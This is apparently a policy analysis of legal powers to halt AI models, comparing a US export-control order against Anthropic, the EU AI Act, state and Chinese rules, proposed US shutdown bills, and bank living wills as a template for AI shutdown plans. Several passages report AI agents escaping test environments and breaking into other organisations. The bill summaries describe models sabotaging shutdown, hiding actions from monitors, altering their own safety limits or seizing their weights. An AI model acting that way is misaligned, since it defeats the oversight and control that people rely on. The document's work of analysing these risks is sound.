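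The shutdown was worldwide partly because Anthropic could not check users' nationality. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it may collect users' citizenship. If a developer can check nationality, an identical letter would cut off foreigners but leave American users connected, including any criminals among them. Export law controls who receives a technology, so it is a poor fit for a model that is dangerous in anyone's hands. The letter also did not stop Anthropic from training a stronger model, or its American staff from using the two models it covered.

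The letter gave no standard that Anthropic had failed to meet and no conditions for getting its models back. Bank regulators, by contrast, must make specific findings before they issue an emergency order, and the bank can quickly ask a court to suspend it. In a letter released by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick what evidence he had used, whether other models could do the same things, and what criteria he would apply in lifting the order. They also asked whether he had followed the notice procedure in the export statute. Without a stated standard, it was hard to rule out a grudge as the motive for the order, since the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the company's refusal to accept the Pentagon's contract terms. Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe models but wants a statute to set out the process.

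The order probably influenced other developers. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and waited for official approval before a general launch. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal". Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, an executive order had set up a voluntary scheme for reviewing models before release and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the threat of export controls in effect turned this scheme into compulsory licensing. If so, courts will find the system hard to examine, because when a company complies with a request, there is no order to challenge.

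### The EU's power to withdraw a model

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act explicitly allows the European Commission to request that a developer restrict the availability of a general-purpose model, withdraw it from the market, or recall it. A withdrawal keeps a model from reaching new customers, while a recall also disables it for those who already have it. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026.

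The Act provides for several earlier steps. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information. It began with this step in August, sending requests to more than 30 AI companies (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). If the answers are not enough to judge whether a company is complying, Article 92 allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate the model, with help from independent experts and access to source code if needed. The AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, a danger serious enough to affect the whole EU market. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold that ARI proposes for American law.

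The AI Office may then open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the promise binding and end the matter. Otherwise, it can request changes under Article 93. It can request measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". A request to restrict, withdraw or recall the model need only be necessary and appropriate. That is a loose standard for the most severe measure, though the developer would at least know which law the Commission was applying.

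Developers also have procedural protections. The Commission must give reasons for a measure and hear the developer first, normally allowing it at least ten working days to respond. It can skip the hearing in an emergency. Before imposing a fine, it must give the developer its preliminary findings and a chance to respond. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

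The power is limited mainly by its reliance on fines. A developer that ignores a request under Article 93 faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web points out that a developer can also be fined just for refusing information, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation. The Act does not let officials take over the developer or replace its managers. Three per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 would be about $490 million, roughly what it spent on compute every eight days at the time. A full year's figure would be larger, but a wealthy developer might still pay the fine and keep selling a profitable model.

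The Commission may soon test these powers. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month. Two days later, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that officials were still studying the companies' answers. The case concerns AI agents that escaped from test environments over the summer. Hugging Face was one victim, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three other organisations.

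It is uncertain whether the Act covers those incidents, and lawyers disagree about its reach, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the companies can argue that the break-ins happened during such testing. The Commission can respond that Article 55 requires developers of the riskiest models to reduce systemic risks from their development as well as from their sale and use. If the companies are right, the Act would apply to a model that misbehaves once customers are using it, but not to one that breaks out of the laboratory before it goes on the market.

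The Commission also has to find staff for this work. Fortune (2026) reported that it was adding 38 people to the AI Office, which can interview companies' employees. The Commission had asked for access to Mythos for months before Anthropic agreed in June.

Regulators can also use older European laws to take an AI product offline. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. The authority's concerns were privacy and children's access, so this power would be of little help against a model that is good at hacking.

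### What American states can do

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but none of them sets up a regulator that can order a model offline.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish and to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only the state's attorney general can sue over breaches, and the maximum penalty is $1 million each. A company that broke a promise in its framework to halt a dangerous model would therefore owe a fine but could keep selling the model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois also requires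 evaluation by outsiders, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to build in the ability to shut a model down completely, including copies under their control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and CSIS found no such requirement in any of the later state laws. An attorney general could perhaps sue under a general consumer-protection statute to stop a company's unlawful conduct, but a court might not issue an order in time to prevent harm.

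### What Chinese regulators can suspend

China controls entry to the market more tightly. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes 2023 rules that require developers to register public-facing models that could influence public opinion, and to pass a security assessment before release. Under Article 21, officials can order a provider to correct a violation, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. Under Article 20, the internet regulator can have other agencies use technical means to block a service based abroad. The assessment covers political content, discrimination and individuals' rights, and Zhang and colleagues recommend adding tests for catastrophic dangers. The rules exempt models that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public in mainland China, so a suspension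 would not stop a laboratory from using a dangerous model internally.

### The powers compared

| Power | Target | Trigger | Speed | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US "is informed" letter | Named models; foreigners' access only | Risk to national security, with no published test for AI | Immediate; Anthropic complied in under five hours | Narrow; a challenger must show that Commerce exceeded its powers or broke the Constitution |
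| EU AI Act, Article 93 | A general-purpose model on the EU market | Measure must be "necessary and appropriate" | Probably weeks or months; faster in an emergency | EU courts, with full power to change fines |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | The company, through reports and penalties | Breach of duties to publish, report or follow a safety framework | No power to order a model offline | State courts |
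| Chinese rules of 2023 | A service offered to the public in mainland China | Refusal to correct a violation, or a serious case | Immediate in serious cases | Possible in law, but courts answer to the Communist Party |

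## Bills that would let a government order a shutdown

Congress has never passed a law setting out when officials may stop an AI model, but its members have proposed several such bills since July 2026. Their reasons include the June order against Anthropic and a break-in by OpenAI's models. Bills that have not passed by 3 January 2027, when the present Congress ends, will lapse. Sponsors can reintroduce them in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both houses, but President Trump could still veto them.

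### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. It would require large AI companies to be able to switch off their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, order them to do so.

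The bill covers a company that runs a powerful AI system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A system counts as powerful if the compute used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices. A cloud company that resells somebody else's model could meet these tests without being a developer. They exclude a laboratory that builds a powerful model but sells nothing, and probably one that only publishes its weights for download. DHS could narrow those gaps, since the bill requires it to update the definitions within 90 days and every year after that.

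Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. DHS would also have to consider requiring milder measures, matched to the severity of the risk, such as slowing the model down, giving it less compute, disabling one of its abilities, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. That last measure is roughly what Notion did during the June shutdown.

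DHS could issue an emergency order once it determined, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

1. Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
2. Conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend, and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.
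3. Concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from the tools that monitor it or shut it down.
4. Loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions or getting hold of its own weights without permission.

An event does not count if it happens during red-teaming (staged attacks that look for weaknesses) or "other structured testing".

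The last two kinds require no harm. Read literally, they would cover a coding agent that switches off a check it was supposed to pass. The main safeguard against overreaction is that any order must be proportionate to the incident.

In other ways the trigger is narrow. An incident must already have happened, so if evaluators found that a model could guide a novice through making a virus, DHS could not issue an emergency order until somebody used it that way. A developer could also break safety rules, for example by hiding its test results or ignoring its own safety framework, without giving DHS grounds for an order. The jailbreak behind the June order might not have qualified, because researchers found it and nobody reported any harm.

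A company ordered to shut down a model would have to preserve its weights and telemetry (the records of what the system did), warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. DHS would then check compliance, inspecting the site if necessary. Keeping the weights preserves evidence and lets the company restart the model if the order turns out to be a mistake, but the dangerous weights still exist and need guarding.

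The company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. DHS would have five days to answer, and if it did not, the request would count as refused. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for lifting one. The same two omissions were among the main complaints about the June letter.

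Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026, so a $20 million daily fine would take more than a fifth of it. DHS could also refer the company to the Attorney General, who could ask a federal court to intervene. Executives who disobeyed the court could be held in contempt, which they would probably fear more than the fine.

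### Would it have covered the Hugging Face break-in?

Lieu and Moran's bill was probably drafted without the OpenAI break-in in mind. Its text is dated 13 July, and OpenAI did not disclose the break-in, which involved two of its models that had escaped during an internal evaluation, until 21 July. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after the disclosure, and Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) presented it as following the hack. In a report reposted by his office, Lieu cited the hack as a reason for the bill, along with the government's action against Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

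That may explain why the bill fits the Hugging Face break-in so badly. OpenAI could argue that its models were in structured testing during the break-in, so no covered incident took place. DHS could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", and that another company's live systems are not one. However, the bill does not define "other structured testing", and it repeats the exclusion for testing in its definition of loss of control. The government would have a stronger case over the agents that misbehaved while OpenAI was training them, since training is not obviously testing.

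The bill's exclusion for testing is a serious gap, because a dangerous new model is most likely to misbehave first during its developer's tests. A short amendment could close the gap by ending the exclusion as soon as a model affects anything outside the test environment. Without one, the bill would have the same weakness over testing as the EU AI Act.

It is also unclear whether the bill covers models that a company uses only internally. The bill applies only to companies that sell access to a powerful system, so it would not cover a laboratory with no customers, however capable its models were. If a company does sell access, DHS could argue that the emergency power extends to every powerful system the company owns, because the definition of such a system depends only on the cost of its compute. The company could respond that the bill concerns only the systems it offers to others.

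### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House on the same day, addresses both problems. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, was the lead sponsor, and Ripon Advance lists Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, as an original cosponsor. According to Policy Gradients, the bill grew out of a nearly 300-page draft called the Great American AI Act.

Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Such a risk is a present or impending one that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from the model helping to make a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human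 oversight, or evading control. The power applies to any company that has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever its revenue.

The section has no exclusion for testing. The Secretary could have treated the Hugging Face break-in as evidence that a catastrophe was close, though the break-in did not itself cause one.

The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary view of the risk. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the Secretary could skip both if the danger was too imminent. The provisional order would lapse within 45 days. To continue the restriction, the Secretary would need to issue a final order with written findings. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on fresh findings. Every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary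 would have to lift it once the developer met them.

To prevent evasion, an order would still apply after the model was modified and, unless the order said otherwise, would cover new models trained substantially on the model's outputs. It would also bind the developer's affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knowingly helped carry on the forbidden activity. A cloud company that kept running the model after learning of the order could therefore be breaking the law. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully broke an order, or directed others to break it, could go to prison for up to ten years.

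Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If it had been law in June, Anthropic could have argued that the export-control letter was unenforceable. The government could have replied that it sent the letter to keep technology away from foreign militaries, not because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

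Trahan has since revised the bill. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, the revision keeps a federal power to block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards. The July text would have overridden state laws on frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting, while the revision leaves stronger state laws in place. Obernolte, the Republican who led the original, has not formally joined the revision.

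### Approval before release

Emergency powers depend on someone noticing the emergency. Several proposals would have officials or outside evaluators examine models before release.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing system, in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would test the models. Under a licensing system, the regulator can withhold approval without proving that a catastrophe is imminent, and the burden of the delay falls on the developer rather than the public. But a model that the developer uses only internally may never come up for approval.

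Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), followed by a discussion draft. Because Maloy is a Republican, it is the only bipartisan proposal of the three that Hashim and colleagues compare. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The Secretary's emergency power to halt models would take effect almost immediately, but most other provisions would not take effect for 18 months, by which time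 today's models will be badly out of date.

An older Senate bill, S. 2938 of 2025, is simpler. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a company could not deploy a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations unless it joined a federal testing programme and handed over whatever the programme requested, including the weights. The fine would be at least $1 million for each day of violation. Failing to cooperate with the tests would therefore make deployment illegal, but the bill does not require a model to pass them. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft, reported by Reuters in September 2026, that would combine a duty of care for AI companies with a power to block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

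ARI's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* would have federal examiners test models and inspect safety practices from the outset. If existing standards did not cover an imminent threat, the government could use an emergency power, subject to prompt judicial review. Private evaluators might take over some of the examiners' work later, but the government would have to approve them and keep its own authority to act.

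### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic has proposed a much narrower power. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model's release or use only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. These thresholds match those in the FRONTIER Act, but the list of causes is shorter and does not mention chemical or nuclear weapons.

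The larger difference is that the Commerce Department could not issue the order itself. It would have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the independent evaluators, as Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. After critics attacked the draft, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the draft's wording on overriding state laws was not precise enough and would change.

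| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Order first or court first | Target | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident has already happened | Homeland Security Secretary | Order first | Systems that large companies sell access to | Up to $20 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Commerce Secretary | Order first | A model's development, release or internal use | Up to $10 million a day; prison for wilful violations |
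| MONITOR Act | A model lacks approval | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Approval before release | A model's release | Approval withheld |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Serious and immediate danger, or a model that seems unacceptably dangerous | Commerce Secretary | Order first | A model, with some limits on the company's growth | Civil penalties; liability to third parties |
| S. 2938 | Developer refuses to take part in federal testing | Federal testing programme | Automatic ban | A model's deployment | At least $1 million a day |
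| Anthropic's draft | Same numbers as the FRONTIER Act, but fewer causes | Federal judge | Court first | A model's release or use | Those for defying a court order |
| ARI blueprint | Imminent threat that existing standards do not cover | Federal government | Order first, then prompt review | Models, including development and internal use | Government alone imposes binding consequences |

### Should officials have to go to court first?

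The best argument for requiring court approval in advance is the June order, which came without written reasons and ended before any judge had ruled on it. A judge who had to approve it first would have asked for the evidence. A mistaken order can also do lasting damage, because business customers who lose a model overnight may move to a competitor for good, even if a court strikes the order down a month later. Federal courts can act quickly, and they issue temporary restraining orders within hours when they have to.

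Critics of Anthropic's draft think it goes much too far the other way. According to Hashim, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the court would have to weigh the harm of blocking a model but would not be instructed to weigh the harm to the public of leaving it available. Calvin also thinks the draft would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order against a frontier model, because it would stop state courts from suspending models over catastrophic risks. Hashim sees the draft as a company's attempt to protect itself after being targeted by a capricious government. That is a fair description of the motive, but the company may still be right about the danger of capricious government action.

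Evidence is a harder problem for the court-first approach. Commerce would need to build a detailed case, separate from the evaluators' findings, about a technology that its developer understands far better than anyone else. In June the two sides disagreed about whether a few software flaws were serious. A judge with no technical training, and no duty to defer to anyone, would have to settle such a dispute while the model stayed online. If the model was helping someone make a pathogen, a delay of a few days could matter a great deal.

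The FRONTIER Act has the opposite weakness, because it restricts court review. A developer could request a hearing at the Commerce Department, which would have 30 days to rule, but courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary made it final. If the Secretary let the order lapse instead, courts could review it only on constitutional grounds. An order that lasted 18 days, as the June one did, could end without court review. The Kill Switch Act would let a company go straight to the D.C. Circuit.

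Financial law offers two workable compromises. A bank has ten days to challenge an emergency order in court, and under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act the government wins by default if a judge does not rule within 24 hours. Either rule would suit AI better than allowing 45 days without review by a judge, or requiring a full trial before anything happens. Officials could act within a day, and would know that they had to defend the decision almost immediately.

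### A precedent from nuclear power

American regulators have used the power to order a shutdown before any hearing in another dangerous field, nuclear energy. On 31 March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the Philadelphia Electric Company to shut down its Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. There had been no accident, and the reactors were not broken. The order took effect immediately, and the company could ask for a hearing afterwards. To restart the plant, the company had to satisfy the NRC that it had a plan for running it safely, and the reactors stayed off until 1989. The company's chairman and president both left in 1988.

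The case is a useful model because the NRC acted on the company's conduct. Under its present rules, the NRC can make an order effective immediately if public safety requires it or if a violation was wilful. None of the emergency powers in the AI bills has the second ground, so a developer that deliberately ignored its safety rules would face an emergency order only if something had already gone wrong or a catastrophe was imminent.

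An AI regulator would find it harder to do the same. The NRC licenses every reactor and posts its own inspectors at the plants, while AI developers need no licence and have no federal inspectors on site. It is also easier to prove that operators were asleep than that a model has hidden abilities. The utility could buy electricity from other plants for its customers, but a business that has built its software around one AI model may find that model harder to replace.

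### Which proposals reach the company?

Most of these powers apply to one model at a time, so a developer could obey an order and keep building its next model. The exceptions are mostly in less noticed parts of the bills.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would require developers with at least $1 billion in AI development spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The Attorney General could sue for up to $1 million a day and ask a court to order compliance. If a developer promised in its framework not to use an unsafe model internally and then broke the promise, a judge could order it to keep the promise. Such an order is the closest any of the bills comes to stopping a developer because it broke a safety rule. California's SB 53 relies on a fine for the same breach. The court's power would depend on what the framework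 promises, and the developer would write the framework itself, subject to federal minimum requirements.

The same bill would bar those companies from developing or operating a frontier model without registering with the Commerce Department. It would give officials no power to refuse or cancel a registration, whereas regulators can refuse or revoke a bank's charter. The fine for not registering is $10,000 a day, which Anthropic earned about every ten seconds in the first half of 2026.

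The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of the Commerce Department that tests models, require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow or the inputs it uses to develop them. The center could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. A limit on inputs would resemble the cap on Wells Fargo's assets. It would also constrain the company's next model, unlike a ban on a single existing model.

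The Kill Switch Act and the July text of the FRONTIER Act would give officials no power to dismiss a chief executive, appoint an administrator or close a company, and Hashim and colleagues mention no such power in the newer bills. Neither of the two July bills would require a developer to plan in advance how it would close, although the Kill Switch Act would require it to keep a working off switch.

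## Living wills: planning a shutdown in advance

Unlike AI developers, the largest American banks have had to plan for their own closure since 2012, under section 165(d) of the Dodd-Frank Act.

The name "living will" probably comes from Mervyn King, then governor of the Bank of England, who told London's bankers in June 2009 that they ought to make a will like everyone else. The FDIC then pressed Congress to adopt the idea, and most lawmakers liked it, according to Zhang's law review article on its history.

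### What a bank files

Section 165(d) covers banking groups with at least $250 billion in assets, and some smaller ones that the Federal Reserve selects. Each group must explain how it could go through a rapid and orderly resolution if it failed. It must fully describe its ownership, assets, debts and contracts. It must also name its main trading partners, the parts of the business that have guaranteed one another's debts, and whoever holds its collateral.

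Regulators' rules require a bank to name its critical operations, the services whose sudden loss could threaten the country's financial stability, such as processing payments for other banks. The bank must then list the subsidiaries, computer systems and staff that keep those operations going. The eight largest banks file their plans every two years and the others every three. They publish a short version and give the rest to regulators in confidence.

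The plan has to work under ordinary bankruptcy law, with no FDIC takeover of the parent company and no public money. Zhang finds this odd. Congress took bank failures out of the bankruptcy courts because slow closures did so much damage, yet it requires the banks whose failure would do the most damage to plan for bankruptcy. Under most plans, though, only the parent company would go bankrupt and the bank it owns would stay open, which makes the requirement less odd.

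### How regulators judge the plans

The Federal Reserve and the FDIC review each plan together for two levels of fault. A shortcoming raises questions about whether the plan would work, and the bank can usually fix it in its next filing. A deficiency could make the plan unworkable. If both agencies agree that a plan is "not credible" or would not lead to an orderly bankruptcy, they send the bank a list of deficiencies and a deadline.

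If a bank misses the deadline or sends back a plan that is still inadequate, the agencies can make it hold more capital or cash, or restrict its growth, activities or operations, until it submits an adequate plan. If it still has not done so after two years, they can order it to sell parts of its business.

The statute does not require anyone, including a bankruptcy judge or an FDIC receiver, to follow the plan when a bank fails. The penalties are therefore for poor preparation, and a bank can incur them even while it is highly profitable. Regulators could penalise a wealthy AI developer in the same way.

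### The 2016 round

Regulators used these powers most forcefully in 2016. On 13 April the two agencies announced that five of the eight largest banks had filed plans that were not credible: Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo. They gave the banks until 1 October to fix the deficiencies.

Two other banks avoided a joint rejection because the agencies disagreed. Only the FDIC rejected Goldman Sachs's plan, and only the Federal Reserve rejected Morgan Stanley's. The agencies found only shortcomings in the plan from Citigroup, the eighth bank. In 2024 Citigroup benefited from a split, when the FDIC found a deficiency in its plan for unwinding derivatives and the Federal Reserve found only a shortcoming.

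Four of the five banks satisfied the agencies by December 2016. Wells Fargo did not. It had still not set clear rules for simplifying its web of subsidiaries, or properly identified the shared services on which its critical operations relied. On 13 December the agencies barred it from setting up new international banking businesses and from buying any nonbank subsidiary. They said that if it had not fixed the plan by the end of March 2017, they would also cap the size of its nonbank and brokerage businesses. The agencies accepted a revised plan in April 2017 and lifted the restrictions. (The cap on Wells Fargo's total assets came a year later and was a separate case.)

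The sanction was mild for a bank that earned most of its money at home, but it worked within about four months. One reason may be that the agencies had said what the next penalty would be and when it would start.

### Plans that nobody used

Living wills have a poorer record in real failures. Silicon Valley Bank's plan went unused when the bank failed in 2023. The bank was too small for section 165(d) and had filed its plan under a separate FDIC requirement for insured banks, so the case is weaker evidence against section 165(d) than it seems. None of the eight largest American banks has failed since 2012, so nobody has tried to carry out one of their plans.

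Credit Suisse is a harder case for defenders of living wills. It was one of about thirty banks that international regulators consider important to the global financial system, and the Swiss authorities had a resolution plan for it. When customers fled in March 2023, officials instead arranged for UBS to buy it for 3 billion francs. The government promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses, and the central bank offered huge emergency loans. Karin Keller-Sutter, the finance minister, said afterwards that winding up the bank under the plan would have been legal but would have done considerable economic damage.

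One reason for this reluctance, according to Zhang's *The Mike Tyson Theory of Financial Regulation*, is that a living will deals with a single firm, while a panic concerns all of them. When one bank closes, depositors wonder which will be next. An orderly closure does nothing to reassure them, but a guarantee covering every bank does.

Regulators also fear trying an untested tool in a panic. Silicon Valley Bank looked like a good candidate for an orderly closure, since more than 90% of its deposits were uninsured and it was unusually exposed to rising interest rates. But on the weekend after it failed, nobody could be certain that its problems were unique, and depositors with political connections were lobbying for protection.

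Zhang would have regulators practise on smaller firms that are "almost-too-big-to-fail", meaning that their collapse would cause real disruption but regulators could plausibly let them fail without endangering everyone else. The article's examples of failures that began with one firm's own troubles include the bank Continental Illinois, which nearly collapsed in 1984, and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, in 1998.

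Zhang's argument about Credit Suisse is open to a reasonable objection. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reviewed the episode later in 2023 and concluded that resolution had been a workable alternative, although the Swiss authorities preferred the sale. Having a usable plan may also have given officials more leverage with UBS and with Credit Suisse's shareholders.

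### Planning as an audit

Some supporters argue that a living will has value even if it is never carried out. They say writing one forces a firm to find out how its parts depend on each other, which may lead it to simplify its structure. Zhang doubts this, arguing that improving how large financial firms govern themselves is "frustratingly difficult" and that the cost of writing a plan is probably small for a big bank that does it repeatedly.

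The 2016 round offers some support for the optimists. Regulators objected to Wells Fargo's plan because the bank had not worked out which services its important businesses shared, and it did that work after they imposed a penalty. This is evidence that a regulator can make a firm map its own operations, but not that the firm would have done so unprompted or that the map would help in a crisis.

Hidden dependencies matter at least as much in AI. During the June shutdown, some businesses may not have known which of their tools called Anthropic's models. Anthropic would have been better placed to list those tools in advance than thousands of customers were to identify them on a Friday night.

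Both parts of Zhang's explanation also apply differently to AI. A safety failure at one developer does not make customers rush to withdraw anything from the others, so a plan for a single firm may be enough, at least when the fault is that firm's alone. A developer can also rehearse its shutdown by switching off a model for an hour at a quiet time, which customers will notice only as a short outage, whereas a bank that rehearsed its own failure would risk a real run.

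### From banks to AI: Mehta's proposal

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) makes the most direct attempt to bring living wills into AI governance. It proposes AI counterparts for six devices from Basel III, the international rules on bank capital agreed after the financial crisis. The counterpart to living wills is "AI retirement and emergency shutdown plans", in which developers commit in advance to ways of safely interrupting or retiring a dangerous model. The expected benefit, which supporters of bank living wills also claim, is that the plans reveal hidden dependencies before a crisis.

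Mehta gives the shutdown plan a single row of a table and does not say what a developer would file, who would grade it or what would happen if it were bad. The proposal would also designate some laboratories as "Systemically Important AI Institutions", based on their abilities, their compute or how many others rely on them, and hold them to stricter standards. Those laboratories would be the obvious ones to ask for a plan.

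Mehta also offers a score for how much damage a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developer did not intend) could do. For a model *m*,

ECAR(*m*) = *C*(*m*) × *A*(*m*) × *R*(*m*)

where ECAR stands for Effective Compute-at-Risk, *C* is the compute used to train the model, *A* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far it can act on its own, and *R*, also from 0 to 1, measures how many systems and people it can reach. Both scales are relative to the most autonomous and most widely used models in the industry. A regulator could use the score to decide which models most need a shutdown plan.

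Suppose a developer's public model took 6 × 10²⁶ operations to train, with *A* at 0.6 and *R* at 0.8. Its score is about 2.9 × 10²⁶. An unreleased model might have taken 2 × 10²⁷ operations, with *A* at 0.9 but *R* at only 0.1 because only the company's staff use it. Its score is 1.8 × 10²⁶, which is lower even though the model is stronger and more independent. Mehta anticipates part of this problem and proposes a minimum *R* for very capable models, so that isolating one would not make it look harmless. Even so, a shutdown plan should probably put the internal model first, since the few systems it reaches may include those that hold the weights.

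Mehta acknowledges four ways the comparison with banks fails. Auditors can check a bank's capital on its balance sheet, but nobody can audit a model's abilities that way. Investors and lenders constantly reprice a bank's risk, but no market does the same for a laboratory's safety. AI abilities change over weeks or months, while credit cycles last years. A central bank can supply large amounts of money to a failing system, but there is no equivalent once a misaligned model has spread. Mehta concedes that a critic could call the framework an imitation of rigour that offers false assurance, and answers that pilot exercises would test it.

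AI developers replace their models so quickly that a shutdown plan updated every two years, like a large bank's, would describe models the developer had already replaced. The developer would need to update the plan for each major model before anyone in the company started using that model.

The proposal also assumes that the main laboratories will comply, and it leaves the problem of noncompliant companies to later work. It would begin as a voluntary pilot run by two parts of the Commerce Department, BIS and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, neither of which has the power to enforce it. This is a large gap because the developer that most needs a shutdown plan may be the least willing to write one or carry it out.

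### What developers have promised

AI companies have promised to stop under certain conditions. The evaluation group METR compared about twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that some included commitments to halt a model's development if worrying abilities appeared before the right safeguards were in place. Mengesha's *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026) described the leading laboratories' commitments as firm, with named bodies responsible for decisions. At Google DeepMind, for instance, internal councils would review and approve the response once a model reached an alert threshold, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025).

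A living will would add to a company's promise about when it will stop by showing outsiders which machines it would shut down, in what order, who would do it, and what would happen to its customers.

AI companies' safety promises have weakened. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, contained commitments to pause. According to Mehta, Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced them with documents called Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. Mehta thinks this makes a formal shutdown plan more necessary. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, found the largest companies had weakened important commitments. The institute still ranked Anthropic first, with a C+.

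A containment plan, which explains how a developer would shut down a model that resisted human control, resembles a living will. Guidelight AI Standards, an organisation that studies safety practices at frontier developers, found that few of the top laboratories had published one, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap*. The others may have plans they have not published. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* named Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies building contingency plans and running through scenarios of a runaway AI.

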